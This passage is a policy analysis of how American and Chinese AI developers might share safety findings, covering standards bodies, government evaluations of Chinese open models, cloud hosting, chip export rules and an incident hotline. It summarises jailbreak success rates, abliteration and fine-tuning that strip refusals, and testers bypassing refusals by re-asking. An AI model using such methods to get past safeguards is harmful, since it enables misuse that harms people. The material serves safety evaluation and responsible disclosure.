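Who attends also limits what these meetings can do. Large companies often send standards specialists, who know the procedure well but may never have met the team that trains the model. An American researcher should use the first few meetings to find out which of her Chinese colleagues can pass a message to that team.

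### Should a Western-led body admit Chinese companies?

One argument for admitting Chinese companies is that a jailbreak that works on an American model may well work on a Chinese one. A Chinese developer that publishes its weights can't repair them afterwards, so it has more to gain than OpenAI does from hearing about a weakness before release. Chinese companies also find things that Western ones miss, and they have less reason to try to share them if nobody invites them to. The organisation that warned BIS about withheld flaws also expected companies shut out of a standards body to write competing standards. That would leave each side with safety tests the other doesn't recognise.

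The Agentic AI Foundation's experience supports this argument. Western companies kept joining after Huawei did, and the foundation continued to announce projects even when the distillation dispute was at its worst.

The objections to sharing are stronger when the information is secret. A collection of jailbreaks shows how to get Claude or GPT to give forbidden answers. Anthropic and OpenAI would be giving it to companies that they, or the US government, accuse of copying their models through false accounts. Sharing with Zhipu also raises a legal problem, because Zhipu is on the US Entity List and the exemption for standards work doesn't cover ordinary confidential sharing.

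Chinese law would make the exchange uneven. If the country's vulnerability rules apply to a flaw, a Chinese member could tell only the maker of the product, while an American member could tell everyone. The industry ministry might also learn what the group told the Chinese member about that member's own product. Even a sincere Chinese member would receive more information than it could share. The American members would notice this and might hold back their best material, which would make the Forum less useful to its existing members.

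For now, these objections are good reasons not to admit a Chinese company to the Frontier Model Forum's confidential agreement. The Agentic AI Foundation is only a partial precedent, since its members share code that will be public anyway. But the objections hardly apply to joint work on methods. The Forum says one of its three tasks is to identify best practices and support the development of standards. It could invite Chinese engineers to help write a public test for fine-tuned models without sharing any jailbreaks with them.

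Baidu's departure from the Partnership on AI is a reason to keep such an invitation specific. A company may find little to do in a broad organisation, but joining to write a particular test gives it a task with an end date. DeepSeek and Tencent would be sensible first choices because both already pay outsiders to test their models and could contribute that experience. If the government published DeepSeek's pending listing halfway through, the standards exclusion should let the group continue most of its work.

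## Exchange through published papers and open models

Western and Chinese engineers learn most of what they know about each other's safety work by reading published papers and running open models. They can do this without contacting each other or travelling, but they see only what the other side has chosen to publish.

### Western methods in Chinese models

DeepSeek trained R1, the reasoning model that drew wide attention in early 2025, with a well-known method. American laboratories had published the basic method years earlier, so DeepSeek could use it without speaking to any of them. At first DeepSeek rewarded the model by simple rules, such as whether a program ran or an answer was correct. In the last stage it added rewards for helpfulness and safety from a separate neural network that predicts which answers people would prefer, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM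 Post-Training* (2024).

DeepSeek's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which later appeared in *Nature*, includes a safety statement. In it, DeepSeek admits that a jailbreak can get R1 to produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning makes such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning can damage the model's safeguards. DeepSeek tested R1 on public and in-house benchmarks, in several languages and against jailbreaks. It rated the safety of the model alone as moderate, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024, and the safety of the model combined with DeepSeek's risk control system as "superior". The higher rating doesn't apply to a downloaded copy run without that system. The statement includes no safety score for the model after fine-tuning.

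Shanghai AI Laboratory also adopted a risk management framework, developed with Concordia AI. It sets "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes, much like the thresholds in the Seoul commitments, and "yellow lines" that give early warning. The laboratory then tested models against the framework. Concordia AI ran the biological and chemical tests for the first report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). The February 2026 edition covers hacking, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research and self-replication, and tests some countermeasures. It doesn't cover biological or chemical risks, so a Western biosecurity team would learn more from the 2025 report.

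The spread of training based on written principles is harder to trace. In 2022, Anthropic published a method in which a model criticises its own answers using a list of principles and learns from the corrections. Tang Jie's plan to build ethics and law into Zhipu's models has a similar aim, but that doesn't show he took the idea from Anthropic.

### Zhipu's guide to releasing open models

In November 2026, Zhipu and Concordia AI published the Chinese document most relevant to the case, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026). It adapts the Shanghai framework to models that anyone can download, and says developers should treat tests of a model's worst-case abilities after hostile fine-tuning as "a necessary step for open-weight release". Three of the eight contributors work at Zhipu.

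If the developer in the case is Zhipu, the safety team can cite a standard that the company helped write. That should be more persuasive than TC260's general warning about open models.

The guide sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. Developers can publish the weights of green models, should restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and should suspend the release of red ones. A developer can't monitor the users of an open model or withdraw it, so the model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. The guide leaves out loss of control because it found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk.

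Zhipu had already tried a staged release. In August it held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Tse and colleagues say vetted security partners tested the model before wider access began.

The guide also recommends filtering dangerous material out of the training data, as Tencent says it did with Hy4, because users can't reactivate knowledge that a model never learned. It cites studies in which filtered models resisted hostile fine-tuning far better than models given safeguards after training, and lost no ability on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give a filtered model a dangerous document to work from. Methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a trained model are weaker, and researchers have undone some of the best with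 as few as ten unrelated training examples.

This is the closest Zhipu has come to the safety framework it promised at Seoul, but it advises developers in general. It asks them to weigh four factors, including how well society could cope with the harm, in one overall judgement, so an outsider with a model's test results often couldn't tell which zone the model belonged in.

Personal contact also helped. Concordia AI held workshops on the subject in Paris and Shanghai, running the Shanghai one with the Western research group FAR.AI. The American researcher Stephen Casper commented on the text.

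### What the West learns from Chinese work

Western researchers can study Chinese open models in ways that developers of closed models don't allow. The academic study *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) found that R1 answered many unsafe requests and seemed substantially less safe than the earlier DeepSeek-V3. The researchers also had R1 write jailbreaks, which worked on R1 itself and on small open models from Google and Meta. A weakness in a Chinese model can therefore matter to Western companies that have never used it.

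Chinese organisations also test Western models. Concordia AI's *10 key insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* reports consistently low risk for the GPT and Claude families and a sharp rise in loss-of-control risk for xAI's Grok. It also finds that reasoning models were much more capable than other models but about equally safe. An American company might find these results more useful than another comparison by its own government, because Concordia AI has less reason to favour the company.

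Chinese researchers are publishing more on AI safety. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers on frontier safety a month over the previous six months, with 11 research groups writing a substantial share. Concordia AI later found that monthly output rose by about 60 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Topics include removing dangerous knowledge from models, misuse in biology and chemistry, and tests for power-seeking. The number of papers published is weak evidence of what DeepSeek or Moonshot does before releasing a model.

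### Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2

In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face used a Chinese open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.2, to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents. It had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse. It first tried frontier models through commercial services, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and did in hours what would usually take days, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

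Neither Hugging Face nor Zhipu had to contact the other. Zhipu's place on the Entity List made no difference, because the list restricts what Americans send to the company, not their use of weights it has published. The model ran locally, so the attackers' data and the stolen credentials stayed inside Hugging Face.

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it benefits from the story. But OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face was already investigating with its own open-source models when the two security teams made contact. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the UN Security Council about the episode and argued that concentrated control of AI is a bigger risk than powerful AI.

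In its first, more cautious account, the company said the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready that they can run themselves. The developer of a closed model could also solve much of the problem by giving verified defenders a less restricted version.

### How the American and British institutes test Chinese models

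Government testers can do to a Chinese model what the team in the case did, and they publish many of their results. The main ones are:

| Tester | Chinese models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | 19 benchmarks | With a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests; American models answered 8% |
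| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks in five fields | About eight months behind the frontier |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Ability, resistance to hijacking, and safeguards | Refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten long hacking tasks |
| UK AISI, summer 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70 short hacking tasks and simulated networks | Four to seven months behind on hacking |
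| UK AISI and CAISI, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 41 tasks in exploiting software, and a simulated network | Scored 32% on the 41 tasks, in which it never gained full control of the target software; completed the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts |

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model's weights and ran them on their own servers. They checked their set-up by reproducing scores that Zhipu had published. Then they sent the model 30 openly malicious hacking requests, both without modification and with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building a software attack step by step without openly malicious wording.

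CAISI ran the American models with their developers' classifiers switched on and GLM-5.2 without any, because a self-hosted copy would run without them. This comparison is fair for someone choosing between a closed service and a downloadable model, but not for judging Zhipu's own chatbot, which may have further protection.

The testers also left GLM-5.2's refusal training in place. They note that people can remove it, for example by abliteration (finding and deleting the part of the weights that produces refusals). The results are therefore a lower limit on the misuse the model allows. They don't measure how much dangerous help a model gives after a few hours of fine-tuning, which is the question in the case.

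UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that safeguards barely slowed its tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past refusals by asking again. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, both open models. The institute says its set-up probably slightly underestimates what the open models can do.

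### Disputes over the tests

People disagree most about how far Chinese models trail American ones. CAISI scores models and tasks on the same scale, and a model's chance of success depends on the gap between its ability and the task's difficulty. Every 400 more points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 percent of the tasks at a difficulty where V4 Pro solves half.

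Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, object that three of the nine benchmarks produce most of the gap. One of the three is private, and CAISI ran only some of the tasks in another and estimated the results for the rest. They also say CAISI gave every model the same simple tools instead of the software each model was trained to work with. Brand thinks the open models are close to the closed ones, while Lambert thinks the closed models are further ahead.

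CAISI's best defence is that it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results. V4 Pro was only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek selected for its own report. Private questions can't leak into training data, but outsiders can't inspect them.

Other measurements give a smaller gap than CAISI's eight months. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026. In November the Israeli security company A Security tested models in its own system of four cooperating agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 percent of the planted flaws per run, more than any of five closed American models. None of the five came from Anthropic, and A Security was testing its own product, but the result supports Brand's point that the surrounding software matters.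 A lag of four to eight months fits most of the evidence.

The politics around the tests may put off Chinese readers more than the methods do. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted", and lists answers that repeat Communist Party narratives alongside failures to resist jailbreaks. In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford complains that people took the report as proof of spying even though it gives no evidence of backdoors in the weights. He is right that it gives none, but DeepSeek's engineers would still have good reason to study the jailbreak results.

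*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security article by a former State Department official, calls for published tests to become the basis for restricting Chinese models in America. It also says that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release and that the results then stayed inside the government for months. A Chinese company may reasonably see such tests as evidence against it. CAISI has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its official tasks include assessing "adversary" systems.

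### What papers and models leave out

Chinese companies publish few safety results that outsiders can connect to a particular model. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked at 857 releases by nine large Chinese companies and found such results for 31, or 3.6 percent. Only nine of the 31 had results available by launch, according to Arab48's account of a Reuters report. The percentage somewhat understates disclosure, because SemiAnalysis counted each size and version separately and didn't apply a main model's results to its variants. The firm also warned that a missing result doesn't prove that a company ran no test.

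Some Chinese companies may test less. Several people told Asia Society that American limits on computing power leave Chinese laboratories with fewer resources for testing. Companies that want those limits lifted have an interest in making this claim, but large safety tests do require a lot of computing power.

Western publications have gaps too. CAISI keeps its biology questions private, so Zhipu can learn that GLM-5.2 answered too many of them but not which ones. Companies on both sides have little commercial reason to describe a safeguard that failed or a dangerous model they decided not to release. Researchers therefore read about more successes than failures, and may spend months on a method that another laboratory has abandoned.

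Safety methods can also make a model more capable. Preference training makes answers more useful as well as safer, and customers will give more work to an agent that resists hijacking. American managers who accuse Chinese companies of distillation may not want to help them with either. Methods for filtering dangerous material out of training data are easier to share, because they remove an ability and give a competitor little other benefit.

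### How to publish the finding in the case

The fine-tuned model's weakness is worth publishing because other developers and the companies that host the model may need to know about it. Papers have already described fine-tuning attacks in general, so a careful account would give attackers little new information.

1. **Warn the developer first.** The team sends the two-page summary with a publication date. If the weights aren't public yet, it asks whether the developer can delay them, as Zhipu did with GLM-5.3.
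2. **Describe the set-up exactly.** The paper names the model version, the numerical format of the weights and the settings. The team first reproduces one of the developer's own published scores, as CAISI did, so that engineers can't easily blame a faulty installation.
3. **Show the change.** It asks the same questions before and after fine-tuning and reports both scores. It also tests another open model. If that model already gives the same help, the new danger is smaller than the raw score suggests.
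4. **Hold back the dangerous parts.** The paper gives the number of training examples and the hours of work, but not the examples themselves. Harmless substitute questions and the scoring code let others check the method. The real questions and the chat logs stay private, and a description of the classifier replaces its code.
5. **Define a repair.** The paper states what score after the same fine-tuning would count as fixed, so the developer can test its next version without writing to the team.
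6. **Make it easy to use in China.** The team posts the paper on an open website, which also takes it outside US export rules, and adds a Chinese summary. It cites Zhipu's guide and leaves out export controls, distillation and the race with China.
7. **Send it to people who can act.** These include the developer's safety lead, the main hosts and Concordia AI. An engineer can pass a public paper to colleagues without explaining why an American competitor wrote to him.

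If the developer's next system card reports a test after fine-tuning, the paper may have had some effect, even if the card doesn't cite it.

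## Cloud hosting, supply and other business ties

A cloud company that sells a Chinese model may have a contract with the model's developer and know an engineer there who answers its messages. The cloud company could use that contact to warn the developer faster than a published paper would. But many business ties involve no contact, because an American company can build a product on a Chinese open model without the developer's knowledge.

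### American companies that use Chinese models

*China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60 percent of American traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, went to open-weight models. Most of these models were Chinese. The figure excludes models that companies run on their own machines. Price explains much of the demand, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token.

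Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells access to several Chinese models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) lists DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.1, a Qwen coding model and two versions of Zhipu's GLM 4.7. AWS can host Zhipu's models even though Zhipu is on the Entity List, because hosting published weights doesn't require sending Zhipu anything.

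Other companies build products on Chinese models. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Airbnb used Alibaba's Qwen for a customer service agent, but told reporters it runs Chinese models only through approved American providers, according to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*. Using Qwen therefore doesn't give Airbnb a contact at Alibaba.

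DoorDash, the food delivery company, told two House committees that it treats everything a Chinese model reads, writes or proposes to do as untrusted. It said it also checks a cryptographic hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, to confirm that nobody has altered the model's files. Neither measure requires the developer's help, but the hash check can't detect a weakness that was in the original weights.

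A company that downloads the weights and runs them itself usually has no channel to the developer. Moonshot may not even know that the company has a copy.

### Three ways to run Kimi K3

Few customers have the hardware to run Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, so most have to use a cloud. Cloud companies have a reason to contact Moonshot because its licence requires any company that sells access to models, and whose group has revenue above $20 million over 12 months, to sign a separate agreement with it before using K3 commercially (quoted in Willison, 2026). Interconnected's *kimis tightrope openness and revenue at once but new us ban risks* calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

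| Route | Who runs the model | Contact with Moonshot |
|---|---|---|
| Download | The customer, on its own machines | None |
| Google Cloud | The customer, on machines rented from Google | Google worked with Moonshot on the set-up |
| Microsoft Foundry | Fireworks AI, an intermediary | Fireworks probably needs a licence agreement; Microsoft's customers have no direct contact |

Google offered "Day 0" support for K3, with tested instructions for running the model, and thanked Moonshot for its "close collaboration". IBTimes UK's *Google Helps Chinese Firm Accused by White House of Copying US AI* reports that a Google source later stressed that customers would run K3 themselves and that Google wasn't selling it as a managed service. Google's engineers were presumably in touch with Moonshot during the eleven days before it published the weights, since the instructions were ready so soon. They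 were evidently discussing how to run the model rather than its dangers, but the contact suggests that an American company can reach Moonshot's engineers before Moonshot publishes a model's weights.

By late August, Microsoft, Amazon and Google were negotiating to host K3 and give Moonshot up to 30 percent of their revenue from it, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The talks were at an early stage, and some questions were unresolved. The one most likely to decide the outcome, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI wants 30% of what US clouds earn from Kimi K3*, was what data Moonshot would be able to see. Moonshot could learn a lot about misuse from real requests, but American customers won't want a Chinese company to read theirs. A host could send Moonshot counts instead, such as how often its filters blocked requests for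 malware.

### Kimi K2.5 on AWS

Moonshot launched Kimi K2.5 on January 27, 2026, and AWS added it to Bedrock two weeks later. The listing doesn't show which safety tests, if any, AWS ran in between. In Global Times' *US cloud giants in talks to host China’s Kimi K3*, Chinese economist Liu Gang says the big American cloud providers have extremely strict screening standards, but he was praising K3, and his remark isn't evidence of any particular test. A team that wants to know what AWS tested, and on which version, has to ask AWS.

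Customers get much of their information from the developer's own documents. AWS's *Kimi K2.5* refers them to the model card for details of the model's development and performance. NVIDIA's trial page for K3 says the model is "not owned or developed by NVIDIA" and links to a separate card.

Bedrock offers optional filters that screen prompts and answers. A customer who doesn't turn them on relies mainly on the model's own refusals. AWS doesn't let the developers of Bedrock's models see customers' prompts or answers, so Moonshot doesn't automatically learn how people misuse K2.5 there. If a customer tells AWS that the model gave dangerous help, AWS can restrict its own service. Whether AWS also tells Moonshot depends on any private agreement between the two companies.

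A fix by Moonshot wouldn't necessarily reach AWS's customers either. AWS plans to keep K2.5 available until at least January 27, 2027. This helps customers who have built products on it, but AWS could still be selling the old version after Moonshot has fixed the fault in a newer one. A warning to a host should therefore name every affected version.

### Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia

A local company, 21Vianet, operates Microsoft's Azure cloud in mainland China separately from the global service. The two companies have to handle ordinary software flaws together, so their security staff probably know each other. But 21Vianet doesn't train the models that a safety team is likely to worry about, and it might be subject to China's rule that software flaws be reported within two days.

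Apple has a more direct tie to a model developer. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, said in February 2025 that Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones in China. Apple would have its own reasons to care how Qwen behaves on its phones, so it could be a useful way to reach Alibaba, though not Moonshot or DeepSeek.

Nvidia sells chips to Chinese companies under American licences. In January 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it would consider sales of the H200 and similar chips case by case (*Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China*). Under the rule in the Federal Register, shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed half the amount shipped for use in the United States, and the recipient must check who uses the chips remotely. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain banned for Chinese companies, including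 their subsidiaries abroad, according to *US says ban on AI chip shipments applies to Chinese firms* in The Independent (Uganda).

Nvidia can learn from these checks who will use its chips, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. Jensen Huang, the company's best-known advocate of selling to China, resigned as chief executive in November.

### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies that couldn't buy the most advanced chips could still rent them in other countries. In January 2025 the analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle, Google and several other clouds. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data centre capacity in a few years, much of it for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

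BIS moved to restrict this on November 16, 2026, with a rule that took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its advanced chips will go to a data centre abroad that provides a large amount of computing to or for a Chinese company. The same applies if the company is a foreign subsidiary whose ultimate parent is in China, or is from Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia or Iran.

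The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how much calculation a chip can do. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates that to about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* equates it to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips.

Suppose Moonshot rents 500 H100s in one European data centre and 300 in another. If a network connects the two sites so that they work as one, Moonshot's total is about 12.8 million units and the supplier needs a licence. If the sites are separate, neither reaches the limit.

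The supplier also has to find out what checks the data centre makes on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre can't or won't say, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use. Data centres that already provide this much computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. Separately, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company and the supplier reports the shipment.

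The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", which suggest products or content to users. A Chinese video app could rent chips abroad to choose the next clip, but not to run a chatbot, and it couldn't use the same exempt computing for both. The exemption is uncertain because, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out, the rule's introduction seems to contradict it by saying that operators serving such systems will need a licence after 90 days.

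The rule also formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) confirms that this removes entry 4E091, the unenforced control on closed weights. That entry has not applied since November 19, but BIS can still restrict closed weights in other ways, as its June letter to Anthropic showed.

China's commerce ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The foreign ministry called the rule economic coercion. Yet on the day it took effect, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate against AI safety risks, Global Times (2026) reports. The chip dispute may make talks less friendly, but it hasn't led Beijing to reject them.

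The rule doesn't appear to restrict an American cloud that hosts Kimi in the United States for American customers. A host abroad that pays Moonshot a share of its revenue may need legal advice, because BIS interprets computing provided "for" a Chinese company broadly. It includes computing provided to a non-Chinese customer that trains models for a Chinese company or provides models to one. Hosting a Chinese company's model is a different activity, but a cautious lawyer would want BIS to confirm that.

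Small safety tests are well below the limit. If an institute in a third country lent Moonshot 50 H100s to test a model, it would use less than a tenth of the permitted amount, though the data centre would have to count anything else Moonshot rents there. The rule will do more to discourage open conversation between Chinese developers and the companies that rent them chips than to prevent such tests. If a developer knows that American officials could see its answers about model training, it will probably say as little as possible.

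### Does business make companies more candid?

Tian Feng, a former head of SenseTime's research institute, told Global Times that sharing revenue would turn cloud companies from buyers into stable partners. If customers spent $1 million on hosted K3 and Moonshot received the full 30 percent it wants, it would earn $300,000. So a host that threatened to withdraw the model would get Moonshot's attention more easily than a safety researcher at a competitor would.

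But the host would lose revenue too, so both companies have an interest in playing down a fault. Many American customers share that interest. The Straits Times' *Trump under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reports that 179 start-ups urged the Trump administration in July not to ban foreign open models. A start-up that depends on Kimi may hesitate to publicise a danger that could strengthen the case for a ban.

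Congress has also given companies a reason not to write to Chinese developers at all, because even an employee's emails helping Moonshot repair a safeguard could end up in a committee report. *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* (Jones, 2026) reports that two House committees asked Anysphere, Cursor's parent, and Airbnb in April for information about their communications with Chinese model providers. The committees' November report recommended banning Chinese models from federal systems. By then, Cursor had told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*.

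Commercial ties probably help most when a fault harms paying customers. If a hosted model leaks their data or obeys a hidden instruction on a web page, they will complain, and the host will press the developer for a fix. Nobody with a contract has much reason to complain about the fine-tuned model, because the people in danger are not customers and the person who fine-tuned it wanted the dangerous help.

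Cloud companies sometimes report dangers that go beyond their customers' complaints. Amazon's researchers reported the weakness that led to Fable 5's suspension in June, even though Amazon sells Claude models. But a company earning money from K3 might be slower to report something that could take the model offline.

### Could the cloud host pass on the warning?

A host could probably help, but the team should ask it for an introduction rather than have it deliver the message. The host's security staff would then only need to say whether they know an engineer at the developer and would forward a request for a call. If the host passed on the two-page summary, its lawyers would have to review a technical claim that its staff hadn't tested.

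Before the weights are public, the best company to ask is one preparing to support the model on its release day, as Google did with K3. Such a company probably already has a contact at the developer, and its engineers have a reason to write to the developer that week. After the weights are published, the team will find more hosts but have less time to limit the harm. OpenRouter listed seven providers of K3 on the day Moonshot published the weights, according to Willison.

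Once people can download the model, the hosts should get the summary directly. A host that sells fine-tuning can inspect customers' training examples and reject those that would remove the safeguards. It can also add a filter to its service and warn customers who use the affected version.

The team would be taking a risk by relying on the same host for the next warning. The US government may still add Moonshot to the Entity List, and American hosts might then stop dealing with it even where the law allowed them to continue. The Chinese government is also considering limits on foreign access to China's best models, according to Outlook India. Either decision could end the business contact while thousands of copies of the older models remain in use.

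## Setting up a direct safety channel between laboratories

A cloud company's contacts can disappear when its contract ends, so an American laboratory and a Chinese developer would do better to agree in advance how each will warn the other. No such standing channel appears to be on public record. Two companies could have a private arrangement, but the recent proposals for US–China channels don't mention one.

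### What the governments have agreed

The two governments are slightly ahead of the companies. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) calls the exchanges "candid, in-depth and constructive". Roytburg reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Within days, both governments announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The quoted passages describe the channel in nearly the same words, and neither defines an incident or mentions companies.

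On November 10, Bessent described plans to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in control, and to create a direct line for serious incidents. He didn't say whether the line was working, according to VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026). A week later, public statements still didn't explain who would staff the line or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

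The Shenzhen meeting on November 19 added little on this point. Xi called for closer communication on AI's security risks, and Trump named super intelligence, farm products and energy as areas for more cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Bessent said the next day that the presidents had also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes that agreement. English-language coverage up to late November didn't report that the incident channel had opened or that the dialogue had met separately, so laboratories can't plan on using either yet.

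### The proposals

Most proposals are addressed to governments. At the UN Security Council in September, Amodei called for a global alert system, to be set up only after governments had agreed on a few easy bans and built ways to verify one another's commitments. Altman asked for fast, shared incident reporting. Amodei's sequence makes sense for treaties, but one company can warn another about a fault without waiting for governments to verify anything.

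The researcher Christopher LaRoche called a hotline "a step in the right direction" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on November 15. He worried that AI agents from one country could accidentally get into the other's infrastructure. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack. An earlier proposal, published in Lawfare in 2024, was modeled on the 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents. It would also have allowed for notice of major training runs, which few companies would willingly give a competitor.

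The most detailed design comes from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. Its paper *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, recommends a narrow, voluntary channel run by civilian agencies. In one option, the State Department and CAISI would host the American end, and China's foreign ministry and internet regulator would host the Chinese end. American companies could reach the channel through CAISI, which already has testing agreements with the main developers. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, comes closer to giving companies a formal role. It proposes a standing dialogue, with industry representatives in its subgroups, that would agree on definitions, share information routinely and review past incidents.

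Lee and Hedlin doubt that such a channel would have much information to pass on. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government. The voluntary White House accord with leading developers sets no reporting deadlines, and the administration's new Super Intelligence Force is working on reporting systems but isn't a regulator. In China, several agencies share supervision of AI, and many of the most experienced technical experts work at research institutes that can't demand access to a company's models.

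Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting is poor in both countries, but they would start building the channel anyway because good domestic systems could take too long to develop. They have the better argument about companies, since a laboratory that finds a fault needs no new law to pass the information on. But Lee and Hedlin are right that a voluntary system lets a company withhold its most embarrassing incidents.

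### What counts as an incident

Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event in which an AI system's malfunction, compromise, misuse or unexpected behaviour endangers life or property and requires an urgent, large-scale response. This excludes slow problems, such as a model that gets worse over time. A swarm of agents loose in a hospital network would qualify, but the fine-tuned model in the case probably wouldn't, because nobody has used it to hurt anyone yet.

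A better term for this case is "hazard", which comes from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The OECD defines it as an event or circumstance in which an AI system could plausibly lead to an incident, according to techUK's *OECD incident report definitions for AI incidents and related terms*.

Two laboratories could use their channel for both urgent incidents and hazards, as long as each message is marked as one or the other. An urgent incident would be an AI system that has broken into someone else's network, or the theft of a dangerous model's weights. A hazard would be a serious fault that the developer may not know about. Accusations of distillation and complaints about a model's political answers should go elsewhere. So should reports of attacks that a company blames on a government, which Elmgren and Koh would also exclude, because an engineer can't answer such an accusation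 and the channel would soon fill up with denials.

### Who sits at each end

Each company should name a duty officer from its security or model-safety team, with a deputy, and give them a shared address that still works after either of them leaves. The duty officer must be able to reach someone at any hour who has the authority to stop a test or delay a release. A government affairs manager would lose hours looking for the right engineer, though she may have more experience with foreigners.

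Older hotlines show why the two officers need to be in touch before anything goes wrong. According to Elmgren and Koh, calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline went unanswered after the United States bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, and again after an aircraft collision near Hainan in 2001. A separate defence line needs 48 hours' notice for a call. Elmgren and Koh want regular non-emergency exchanges, and *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also calls for "a habit of talking". For two companies, a test message on the first Monday of each month would be enough. It takes a few minutes and quickly shows whether the contact has changed jobs.

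### What a message contains, and how the reader knows it is real

A first message should fit on one page and cover:

- whether it concerns an incident or a hazard, and how sure the sender is
- the model and version, or the systems affected
- what happened, with dates and times
- what the sender has already done
- what the sender wants the recipient to do
- who else knows, including any government office
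- when the next message will come.

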